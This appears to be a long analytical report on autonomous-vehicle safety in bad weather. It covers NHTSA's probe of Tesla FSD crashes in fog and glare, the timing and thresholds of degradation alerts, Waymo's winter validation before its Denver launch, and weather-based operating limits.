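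On November 28, 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to the CarComplaints article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and started work on an update to the degradation detection the next day.

NHTSA cited four crashes when it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in a second document with the same title (2026). An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, as the electric-vehicle news site Electrek explains in *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*.

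| | Preliminary evaluation, October 2024 | Engineering analysis, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Injury incidents | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |

The 2026 figures list two injury incidents but only one injured person. The second incident may be the fatal crash, or a crash for which NHTSA has no injury count. The table supports Electrek's figures of one death and one injury, not two injured survivors.

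NHTSA also narrowed the alleged defect. In its first set of questions to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency defined the defect as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility, which could include driving too fast in fog. By 2026 the alleged defect was a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Investigators can test this without first deciding how well FSD ought to see in fog. Both definitions exclude conditions the car can clear itself, such as rain that the wipers can handle.

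### What NHTSA found

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes with missing or late alerts. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

FSD missed the vehicle, and on the same stretch of road the degradation detection did not warn in time that FSD might miss one. Both depend on the same cameras, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. A completely white image should be easy for software to flag, but glare that hides one car in an otherwise sharp image is probably much harder to detect, because most of the image looks normal.

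According to Tesla's own analysis, the update it began developing in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is weak evidence for the update. A crash could count as affected even if a slightly earlier alert would only have lowered the speed of impact. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 70%. Tesla also made updates in response to known crashes, so some of the nine may have guided the design. Testing an update on the crashes that prompted it tends to overstate its benefit, much as testing a detector on its training data overstates its accuracy.

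NHTSA has concerns about the updated version as well as the original. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. NHTSA also listed six recent, possibly related incidents that it still had to analyse when it opened the engineering analysis. In a separate case, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit query into Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

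### How early an alert has to come

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels another 30 m for every second that an alert is late. Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks the lane, the driver brakes 1.5 s after the alert, and the road is dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7. The distance from the alert to a standstill is

30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81) ≈ 45 + 66 = 111 m

At its original speed the car covers 111 m in 3.7 s, so the alert has to come at least 3.7 s before the car would reach the stopped vehicle. A driver who takes 2.5 s to react needs 4.7 s of warning. The table shows the car's speed when it hits the stopped vehicle.

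| Alert before impact | Distance left | Impact speed, 1.5 s reaction | Impact speed, 2.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | 108 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 2 s | 60 m | 95 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 3 s | 90 m | 60 km/h | 95 km/h |
| 4 s | 120 m | stops | 60 km/h |
| 5 s | 150 m | stops | stops |

An alert one second before impact comes too late to help either driver. Even at half the speed, the driver who reacts faster needs 2.6 s of warning. These reaction times are assumptions. The 24 requests in NHTSA's July 2 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), include one for the company's own research on how quickly drivers intervene.

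The agency has also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. If a dust cloud with a stopped vehicle in it comes into view 6 s ahead, and the system takes 2 s to recognise it and another second to issue the alert, the driver has 3 s left. According to the table, even the faster driver then crashes at 60 km/h.

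How much a warning helps the driver depends on the condition. In glare, a person with a lowered sun visor may see a car that the camera cannot. In fog with 50 m visibility, the driver will not see a stopped vehicle much before 50 m either, and stopping from 30 m/s takes more than twice that distance. An alert at the edge of the fog helps only if the driver or the car slows down at once. NHTSA has therefore also asked whether FSD brakes, slows or steers before it hands over control.

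### Missed hazards and false alarms

Degradation detection software repeatedly classifies visibility as good enough or not. Its errors are missed hazards (false negatives) and false alarms (false positives). Unlike finding cars in a scan, this task also has countable true negatives, the moments when visibility is good and the software correctly raises no alarm. NHTSA has asked for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, along with the alarm threshold, for two parts of Tesla's software, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker.

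Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers test such software on 200 video clips with poor visibility and 2,000 with good visibility. The software gives each clip a degradation score from 0 to 1.

| Alarm threshold | Poor-visibility clips flagged | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 20 | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |

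Lowering the threshold avoids 60 misses and adds 180 false alarms. Poor visibility is much rarer on real roads than in this test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms there.

These counts leave out timing, because an alarm half a second before a crash still counts as a true positive. Suppose the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the last 5 s before an obstacle. A threshold of 0.8 then gives 1 s of warning, 0.5 gives 2.5 s, and 0.2 gives 4 s. Only 4 s is enough for the faster driver in the earlier table. A manufacturer could report high recall even if most of its alarms came too late to use, so a regulator needs to know when the alarms came as well as the counts.

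A false alarm that only sounds a chime is annoying, but one that makes the car brake on a motorway can lead to a collision from behind. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed an investigation of 695,000 Tesla cars after more than four years, lists about 25,900 incidents, or roughly 37 per 1,000 cars, and no crashes or injuries. The incidents did not necessarily involve misjudged visibility, but they show how common complaints about unwanted braking can be and why Tesla would want fewer of them.

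If Tesla reduces false braking by raising a threshold, FSD will usually miss more real hazards. Better training data or labels can reduce both kinds of error. NHTSA has asked which method Tesla used in each relevant update since April 2023, and whether detection of real hazards got worse.

### Training examples and unrecognised conditions

NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust it used to train, validate and test the degradation software. It has also asked for ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the software. An investigator could use these examples to check, for instance, whether the "fog" clips include dense fog or only haze. The counts matter because even a large training set can contain very little dust, in which case a dust cloud may be unfamiliar input for the software meant to flag it.

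The agency also wants the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with a measure of severity such as visibility range. A manufacturer needs these figures to set a sensible threshold, because visibility that is good enough at 50 km/h is too poor at 108 km/h.

Investigators asked Tesla for the conditions that FSD cannot recognise, but Tesla can list only those it has found. It could find more by searching its records for crashes and sudden driver interventions that happened without an alert, though the labelling limits that hampered its crash count would also hamper this search.

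Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance, and NHTSA has asked for a definition. In software testing, a regression usually means that a new version fails at something an older version did correctly. An update could improve average performance and still make performance in dust worse.

### From a red alert with a chime to a silent yellow one

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. Tesla's reasons are not public. A plausible argument for the change is that glare often lasts a second or two and needs no response, so drivers who hear a chime each time may learn to ignore it.

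A driver has to look at the screen to notice a silent symbol. If a driver glances at the screen every 4 s, the alert will go unseen for 2 s on average, in which time a car at 30 m/s travels 60 m. This delay adds to the reaction time in the table above and is longest for inattentive drivers, who need the warning most.

The change cannot explain the fatal crash, which happened in 2023. To judge its part in later crashes, investigators would need to know which alert each driver received and when. NHTSA has asked for the time between the last visibility alert and the crash, and for separate counts of visual alerts, alerts with sound and alerts that the driver never sees. The last count could be especially informative, because if a car recorded poor visibility but did not alert the driver, the fault was in the warning rather than the detection, and more training examples would not fix it.

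### The "Radar Saves Us" document

The material Tesla supplied in the first phase included an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only driving. The agency has asked for related emails, meeting notes, test records and data.

The document's contents are not public. Electrek argues that it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects situations that cameras miss, which is a reasonable guess from the title. But the document could describe a handful of striking cases without counting the times when radar caused needless braking. It would be strong evidence only if Tesla had compared the same drives with and without radar and counted both missed situations and needless braking.

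Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told Electrek that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". In the same exchange, he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made the choice. The earlier K-Radar results suggest that radar would often have registered a vehicle ahead in fog, but they do not show that FSD would have used the reading correctly in any of the nine crashes.

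### Tesla's case and its public claims

Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the agency upgraded the investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over 'Full-Self Driving'*. Its main defence is presumably driver supervision. FSD is a Level 2 system, and Tesla states in a footnote on its website that drivers must actively supervise it.

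Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, NHTSA thinks the drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. In discussing the operational design domain in its 2024 letter to Tesla, the agency also said that drivers may not realise they are responsible for deciding whether conditions are suitable for FSD.

Some of Tesla's public statements make that misunderstanding more likely. NHTSA lists 15 examples and has asked Tesla whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. Tesla wrote on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. He answered "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" when asked about texting while using one version of FSD. The whiteout claim may be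 true in the sense that FSD has completed such drives, but a video of a successful drive does not show how often FSD fails in a whiteout or whether it would warn the driver first.

In another of the listed posts, Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that this data lets FSD react safely to any scenario, however rare. More examples can help a model handle unfamiliar input, but they can't recover information missing from the input.

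According to NHTSA, Tesla also announced a newer technology called "direct photon counting" on an earnings call in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software reads the camera sensor's raw measurements of light instead of a processed image. If so, it could preserve faint contrast. A 12-bit raw reading has 4,096 brightness steps, 16 times as many as an ordinary 8-bit image. In the earlier example of a dark coat 75 m away in dense fog, the half-step difference in brightness would become 8 steps. Noise might still hide that difference in a single pixel, but software can average over many pixels.

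Strong glare is harder to handle because a saturated pixel has the maximum value in the raw data too. The word "eliminates" therefore needs supporting test results, which NHTSA has requested from Tesla. NHTSA has also asked which hardware and software versions have the feature, whether Tesla thinks it would have helped in each crash, and whether Tesla adjusted the degradation thresholds because of photon counting. The last question matters because a change in the camera data is a distribution shift for degradation software that Tesla trained on the older images.

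### What nine crashes cannot show

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these documents, because they do not give the distance FSD has driven in poor visibility. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles if that distance were 10 million miles, but a hundredth of that rate if it were a billion. The number of vehicles, 3.2 million, cannot replace the missing distance, since some owners use FSD daily and others hardly ever. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather, so it would still have to estimate how much of that driving took place in fog, glare or dust.

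Human drivers crash in fog and glare too, so a crash rate for FSD would also need to be compared with theirs in the same conditions. The nine crashes do not show whether FSD is safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

The crashes also don't show how often the degradation detection works, because when a timely alert leads a driver to brake, there is usually no crash to report. Nine failures could come from software that misses most hazards or from software that catches nearly all of them over a very large number of drives.

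Individual crash records can reveal a common fault even without a crash rate. NHTSA has asked for vehicle video, logs and FSD's planned path in each crash. The problem was probably unfamiliar input if a person can pick out the vehicle ahead in the video, and information loss if nobody can. Several crashes with the same cause would be a good reason to change the software, whatever the average crash rate.

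### After the August deadline

Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to answer NHTSA's 24 requests, or it could face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on eight of them, and the agency agreed the next day to extend the deadline for those to September 23 (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight requests cover photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", regressions, details of the crashes, Tesla's tests, its software changes, its driver alerts and its efforts to reduce false braking.

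The August date still applied to the other 16, which include the alarm counts and thresholds, detection delays, the switch to a yellow alert and the accuracy of Tesla's public claims. By early December 2026 there was no sign that NHTSA had closed the engineering analysis or sought a recall, and Tesla's answers did not appear to be public. Tesla can ask the agency to treat its answers as confidential business information, so the alarm counts may never be published.

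## Waymo's validation for snowy cities

A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so its operator has to decide in advance whether it can handle a city's winter. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Denver on September 1, 2026. Denver averages about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Waymo has described in some detail how it prepares for snow, but it has published few numbers on how well its vehicles drive in it.

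### From Lake Tahoe to Denver

Waymo began cold-weather testing in 2012, when it was still a Google project, by driving modified Lexus cars around Lake Tahoe. Fortune (2017) reported that it returned in March 2017 with Chrysler minivans to collect snow data for training its software. Later that year it started winter driving in Michigan, where it already had a development centre. Waymo wrote that it wanted to see how the sensors performed in wet, cold conditions and to teach the cars to handle skids on icy, unploughed roads.

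In the winter of 2024–25, Waymo tested in Michigan, upstate New York and Truckee, a town high in California's Sierra Nevada, according to Smart Cities Dive. Its Michigan testing has included the very snowy Upper Peninsula. In summer 2025, David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said the company had "not yet validated" its system for fully driverless operation in snow. By October 2025, it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver*.

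Waymo took a year to prepare for its Denver opening. Cars with human drivers began mapping the streets in September 2025, and in December Waymo still had no date for letting the software drive there, according to Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025). The company had hoped to open early in 2026. In July, fully driverless rides were still weeks away, according to Metzger's *No-mo drivers* (2026). Chuang's *Waymo cars will land in Denver “soon”* (2026) reported that by late August, dozens of Waymo's new Ojai vans had been carrying employees for more than a month and often drove around empty. The public service started with selected riders in a 60-square-mile area, according to Prentzel's *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (2026).

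Detroit and Minneapolis are at earlier stages. Waymo announced both cities in November 2025. In Detroit, it began driverless tests downtown in October 2026, according to WXYZ's *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (2026), but a month later it had given no date for public rides. In Minneapolis, it started with human drivers at the wheel and had not opened a public service by September 2026. Minnesota law was unclear on autonomous vehicles when Waymo arrived, the Star Tribune reported.

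When the Denver service opened, Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow, according to TNW. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published any figures on driverless trips in snow, in Denver or elsewhere.

Waymo's general safety record is strong. Waymo reports that in 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. But the data include hardly any snow, because they come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco and end two months before the Denver service opened.

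### Sorting winter into conditions

*Creating an all-weather Driver* sets out four steps. Waymo classifies winter conditions, designs one system to handle them all, validates it on roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and then opens service in stages.

The classification covers snow in the air (from a light dusting to a whiteout), snow and ice on the road surface, and snow piled beside the road. Waymo's pictures show icy streets, well-ploughed roads, tyre tracks, light dustings, falling snow and slush as separate conditions. Sorting drives this way lets engineers count the miles in each condition and see where they have too few.

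The total mileage can hide such gaps. If Waymo had 50,000 snowy miles, spread evenly over six road conditions, three rates of snowfall, and day and night, each of the 36 combinations would have about 1,400 miles. Real driving is much less even, so some combinations would have almost none. Waymo has not broken down its total by condition or separated the miles its software drove from those a human drove. Human-driven miles provide training data but don't test the software's driving.

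A classification also includes only the conditions someone has thought of. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Smart Cities Dive that safety is about the things nobody expected.

### One system for every city

Waymo uses the same basic software everywhere. Robert Chen, its product lead for weather, told the Star Tribune that the system driving in foggy San Francisco would also drive in snowy Minneapolis. His claim is plausible for much of the task. A cyclist who signals left is likely to turn left in either city, so a planner that has learned this in California does not have to relearn it. But the sensor readings of the cyclist may be quite different in snow.

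Waymo's own research supports the more general part of the argument. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes models of different sizes trained to predict how road users will move and to plan the vehicle's path. Performance improved with scale, including in closed-loop tests, where the model's actions affect what happens next. With more computing power, it was best to increase model size 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. If computing needs are proportional to model size times data, a tenfold increase in computing is best used to train a model about 4 times as large on about 2.5 times as much data.

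These results concern prediction and planning, so they do not show whether the sensors and detector will find a cyclist in a snowstorm. The average could also improve while results in rare weather remain poor.

Insurers face a related question when Waymo enters a new city, because they have to set a price before there are any local crashes to count. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, models how far crash data from other cities can fill the gap. In the simplest version, the estimate for a city is a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of its own crash rate and the rate across all cities. The weight on the city's own rate is

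Z = nτ² / (nτ² + 1)

where n is the number of crashes recorded in the city and τ measures how much crash rates differ between cities. With 100 crashes and τ = 0.1, meaning that rates typically differ by about 10%, Z is 0.5. A new city has no crashes, so Z is zero and the estimate comes entirely from elsewhere.

Jang applied a fuller version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The weights on each city's own record ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so local data counted for less than half even in these cities. Combining data across cities predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately.

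The model can also give more weight to similar cities. Similarity depends on road layout, population, commuting habits, land use and human crash history, but not on weather. Weather enters the model separately, as the share of operating hours with rain or fog. Jang uses the model to estimate a crash rate for Denver, but data from four cities with little snow cannot show how much that rate changes with snow. The estimate of τ may also be too small, because the four cities differ less from each other than from a city with snowy winters.

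### Keeping the sensors clear

The Ojai has lidar, radar and 13 cameras. For winter, Waymo has added tiny wipers to the rooftop lidar and more powerful heaters to all the sensors (Hawkins, 2025, *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, The Verge). The vehicles also use cleaning fluid (*Waymo launches driverless car testing in Detroit*, TV20 Detroit).

The equipment addresses a serious problem, since heavy snow covered the camera, lidar and radar on Paek and colleagues' test car within five minutes. Keeping the sensors clear also makes them less likely to all fail at the same time. The equipment doesn't remove the snow in the air between the sensor and the car ahead.

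Waymo says it has also redesigned its lidar and radar processing to see better through rain and snow, according to Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?*. The company has not published how much snow the cleaning system can remove per minute, or how far the lidar can detect a pedestrian in heavy snow. Waymo could measure both fairly easily in its snow chamber.

### Telling snow from ice

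Waymo says its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking to match. This addresses changes in the road scene.

The difference between snow and ice greatly affects how fast a car can safely drive. Suppose a car must be able to stop within 30 m, ignoring reaction time. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.25, it can drive at 44 km/h. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, it has to stay below 28 km/h. If the software mistakes ice for packed snow and drives at 44 km/h, the car needs 75 m to stop.

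Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that black ice is nearly invisible even to advanced sensors. But Chen told Hawkins that Waymo's existing system can handle black ice, and cited a spell of sub-zero weather in Austin. Both may be right, because a car can respond to ice it hasn't seen. Waymo writes that its vehicles sense the road by feel as well as by sight, which presumably includes detecting wheel slip. But a car that detects ice only when its wheels slip may already be going too fast.

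When one Waymo slips, it sends the location to the rest of the fleet, Chen said, which could help the next car. The warning's usefulness depends on how often cars pass. Suppose 40 cars serve Denver's 60 square miles, each square mile has 15 miles of street, and each car averages 12 mph. Together they would drive 480 miles an hour on a 900-mile network, so a car would pass a given stretch about once every two hours, more often on main roads and less often on side streets. After sunset, meltwater can freeze sooner than that, and a gritting lorry can make a warning out of date in minutes.

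The cars also measure the weather. Waymo (2022) described how its vehicles classify weather partly from raindrops on the sensor windows, and how it combined its sensor data with readings from dedicated visibility sensors. Comparing the two checks the car's estimate against an independent instrument.

### Snow-covered signs and maps

Snow can hide a sign or lane marking completely, or cover enough of it that the software misreads it. Koopman told Hawkins that a person who sees a third of a stop sign still recognises it, while a machine-learning system may not if its training data lacked partly hidden signs. Such signs are unfamiliar input, so training on more examples of them should help. Morteza Lahijanian, a robotics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, raised a similar doubt with The Denver Gazette (2025), and also asked whether hail could damage the sensors on the roof.

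Waymo maps lane markings, stop signs and crosswalks before it opens in a city, so a car can use the map to locate a stop sign hidden by snow. Eran Ofir, chief executive of the driving-software company Imagry, objects that cars which rely on maps may have trouble in winter storms. A snowbank can take up half a lane, and traffic may follow tyre tracks that don't match the mapped lanes. A map also lacks a temporary sign that went up that morning. Imagry sells software that works without maps, so Ofir has a commercial interest, but his objection is reasonable because a car still needs its sensors to detect what snow has moved or added.

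### Roads, closed courses and simulation

Road tests show how the whole system behaves when it faces falling snow, dirty sensors, ice and impatient drivers at the same time. They can also reveal problems nobody expected. Their main weakness is that engineers can't choose the weather or repeat a storm to test new software.

On a closed course, engineers can repeatedly make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. They can measure friction and stopping distance, and compare software versions under nearly the same conditions. A snow chamber gives them similar control when testing sensors. Neither the course nor the chamber reproduces how people in a particular city drive and walk in snow.

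Simulation can supply events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Waymo gives the example of the 2025 New Orleans snowstorm, which it calls a once-in-100-years event, and has shown a simulated car driving down a snowy Bourbon Street. Chen said the company uses generative models, and other models that distinguish wet, powdery and slushy snow, to get more from its limited data. Waymo's account of its winter method doesn't include a measure of how closely the simulated snow matches real snow.

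*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used Nvidia's Cosmos model to generate camera images and lidar scans together for one motorway scene. They kept the road and traffic controls fixed and changed only the sentence about the weather. They ran each of ten kinds of weather with three random seeds, for 30 runs in total. In snow, 54% of lidar measurements returned an echo, 0.93 times the share in sunshine. The average intensity of the echoes rose in snow and fell in wet weather.

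The model had learned that snow affects lidar as well as the camera image. But lidar intensity was only about 0.04 higher in snow than in sunshine, with a stated spread of 0.028 for snow, and the test did not compare the scans with scans from real snow. Higher intensity could be right for snow-covered ground, but measurements in real snowfall have found weaker echoes.

Older simulators calculate the effect of snow from physics. Yang and Bos point out that these simulators mainly model flakes in the air and leave out the snow that settles on cars and the surroundings. Learned simulators can include both, but one trained on a company's few snowy drives may have the same gaps as those drives. If its training data contains no half-buried stop signs, for instance, it may not generate a realistic one. Testing the driving software in that simulator would then miss the failure that Koopman describes.

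### A test winter with little snow

Chen told Hawkins that snow is often less than 5% of Waymo's driving data, and that rarer conditions are a fraction of a percent. The mileage suggests an even smaller share for snow. When Waymo reported tens of thousands of snowy miles, it had more than 100 million driverless miles in total. Even 100,000 snowy miles would equal 0.1% of that, though the comparison is rough because some of the snowy miles probably had a human driver.

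Developers can partly compensate by using the snowy drives more often in training. Tang and colleagues' detector, for example, did best in snow when about three quarters of its training data was snowy. But repeating a drive does not add new streets or new kinds of snow.

Denver was supposed to provide more data, but Westword reported in March 2026 that the city had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century while about a dozen Waymo vehicles mapped it under human supervision. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, had told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo needed four seasons of data in the Northeast before carrying paying riders there. Waymo collected a full year of data in Denver, but that year's winter was unusually easy.

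In *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, Waymo replied to Fish that its Denver cars do not depend on local snow because what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet, whether that vehicle is driving through snowstorms in Minneapolis or record cold in Florida. In March, Waymo released videos of its cars in winter conditions in Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington. The Philadelphia clip shows a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, while conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit were harder, according to PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026). The videos show that the cars can drive in such conditions, but not how often the person at the wheel had to take over.

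### What Minneapolis can show about Denver

Waymo's reply is partly convincing. A snowflake reflects a laser pulse the same way in both cities, and a detector that has learned to find snow-covered cars in Minneapolis should find them in Denver. In the earlier notation, P(x | y), the distribution of sensor readings for a given scene, should be similar when the snowfall is similar. But P(y), the frequency of each scene, can still differ.

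Denver probably also gets a larger share of wet snow than Minneapolis, because its winters are milder and more of its snow falls close to 0 °C. Wet snow sticks to sensor covers more readily than dry snow, and its meltwater can block most of a radar's signal. A car that has performed well at −15 °C in Minnesota may therefore not have faced the hardest conditions for its radar. Engineers can test those conditions in a snow chamber, where they can set the temperature.

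Cities also differ in ways unrelated to sensors, such as how soon they plough and which streets they leave unploughed. Zhu notes that inconsistent ploughing and partly covered roads are difficult for autonomous vehicles. Waymo accepts that these differences matter, at least for running its service. It told PhillyVoice that it was learning how each city responds to snow, including road maintenance, closures and changes to public transport. It was also refining pickup and drop-off points where there are snowbanks.

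Waymo could measure how well its winter experience transfers by training a version of its software without any snowy drives from Detroit, testing it on those drives, and comparing the result with that of a version trained on all cities. Repeating this for each snowy city would show how much performance drops in a city whose snow is new to the software. Jang tests the crash model in a similar way, by leaving out one city at a time. Waymo has winter recordings from at least six cities, which is probably enough data for a first attempt, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

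### Deciding that a vehicle is ready

Waymo opens a city in stages. A Waymo representative told ArcaMax that a trained employee first drives the car manually, then sits at the wheel while the software drives. After that the car drives with nobody at the wheel, and eventually the public can ride. Each stage limits the harm from problems that the previous one missed.

But a stage tests cars only in the weather that occurs during it. Denver's driverless stage before public opening ran in July and August, so it could not have tested driverless cars in snow there. Detroit's began in October. If it continues into the winter, Waymo can observe driverless cars in snow there before it takes public passengers.

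*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's formal method for assessing the risk that remains in a new deployment, including twelve acceptance criteria and the process for deciding whether to approve it. According to a Waymo statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), the criteria together are meant to establish that the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended location, reduces known risks and has monitoring to catch new ones. Waymo (2025) says no other autonomous vehicle company had shared this much detail about its safety processes.

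Outsiders can evaluate Waymo's method from the paper, but they would need a city's results to tell whether approving service there was justified. Waymo does not appear to have published how its Denver service scored on the twelve criteria, or whether the approval covers driving in snow.

Other developers also struggle to tell when they have enough evidence. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, found this problem more basic than producing more test results. The engineers reported no generally effective way to define "safe enough".

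Some uncertainty will remain when a service opens. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) notes that Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until deployment. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company then monitors whether its vehicles perform as well as it assumed when approving deployment. Waymo can begin that check for snow in Denver only when its driverless cars operate in snow there. If it pauses service in every heavy storm, as it did ahead of storms in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026, it protects riders but learns little about how its cars would have performed.

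In Denver, the decision is largely Waymo's. The city's transport department says it has no regulatory role in how the cars operate, according to CBS News' *Driverless Waymo cars coming to Denver*. TNW reports that a system's official approval in the European Union covers the weather in which it may drive. Waymo wants to open in Munich by late 2027, so it may have to give a regulator evidence about winter driving that it has not published in the US.

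### Tesla and May Mobility

Tesla started testing about two dozen of its Cybercab robotaxis around Detroit in early November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*. The production model has no steering wheel, but the test cars have temporary ones and human drivers. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes Tesla as betting that relying on cameras alone will make large fleets affordable.

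May Mobility, another US company, has carried passengers through several winters in Grand Rapids, a small city in northern Minnesota. Its goMARTI service began there in 2022 with a human operator in each vehicle.

| Company and place | Sensors | Human at the wheel | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Denver | Cameras, radar, lidar | No | Public, since September 2026 |
| Waymo, Detroit | Cameras, radar, lidar | No, in downtown tests since October 2026 | No public service |
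| Tesla, Detroit area | Cameras | Yes | No public service |
| May Mobility, Grand Rapids | Cameras, radar, lidar | Yes | Public, since 2022 |

May Mobility has the longest winter passenger service of the three, but its operators can take over when the software can't drive. The share of snowy miles the software drove without help is therefore better evidence of its ability than the number of winters. The same applies to Tesla's tests while drivers remain on board.

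Experts disagree about which sensors are better for snow. Koopman expects cameras to have a lot of trouble with blowing snow and radar to help. Ofir has more confidence in Tesla, partly because a system with several kinds of sensor has to compare their readings, which can delay its reaction. The delay seems a minor drawback, since an extra tenth of a second at 50 km/h adds only 1.4 m to the stopping distance. The K-Radar results also favour Koopman's view, because adding lidar to a camera-radar system improved detection in heavy snow.

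Waymo and Tesla are both testing in the Detroit area and could drive through the same storms this winter. Outsiders could then compare the two systems directly if both companies published their snowy miles, the share of those miles driven by software, and the number of times a person had to intervene. For Waymo's driverless cars, the equivalent of an intervention would be an unplanned stop or a request for remote help.

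## Operating limits and service pauses in severe weather

A company can specify the weather in which its automated vehicles may drive, measure the conditions, and stop the vehicles when conditions go outside the limit, rather than make them handle every kind of weather. The US company Aurora used this approach to keep its driverless trucks out of the rain for their first nine months. Waymo also used it, but several of its robotaxis still entered floodwater in 2026.

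### From the forecast to the roadside stop

Suppose an operator decides that its robotaxis may drive in rain of up to 20 mm/h. It can enforce the limit at several points, each with better information than the one before and less time to act:

1. **Forecast.** A day ahead, forecasters can often predict heavy rain for a region but not for particular streets. The operator can send out fewer cars or cancel the service.
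2. **Alerts and weather radar.** In the last hour or so, these narrow down the area. The operator can stop accepting rides there and close roads on the cars' map.
3. **Fleet measurements.** The first cars to reach the rain measure it, and the operator redirects the others.
4. **Onboard decision.** Each car compares its own measurements with the limit and continues, slows down or ends the trip.
5. **Minimal risk condition.** A car that can't continue looks for a safe place to stop and waits for help.

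A car caught in weather outside its operating limit still has to stop safely, so it must be able to stop safely in worse weather than it can normally drive in. Pausing service early avoids this problem, but it also cancels rides on days when the storm misses the city.

The operator also needs a separate rule for restarting. If cars stop when rainfall reaches 20 mm/h and resume at 19, a shower that hovers around 20 will stop them repeatedly. They could instead resume at 10 mm/h, or after half an hour below the limit.

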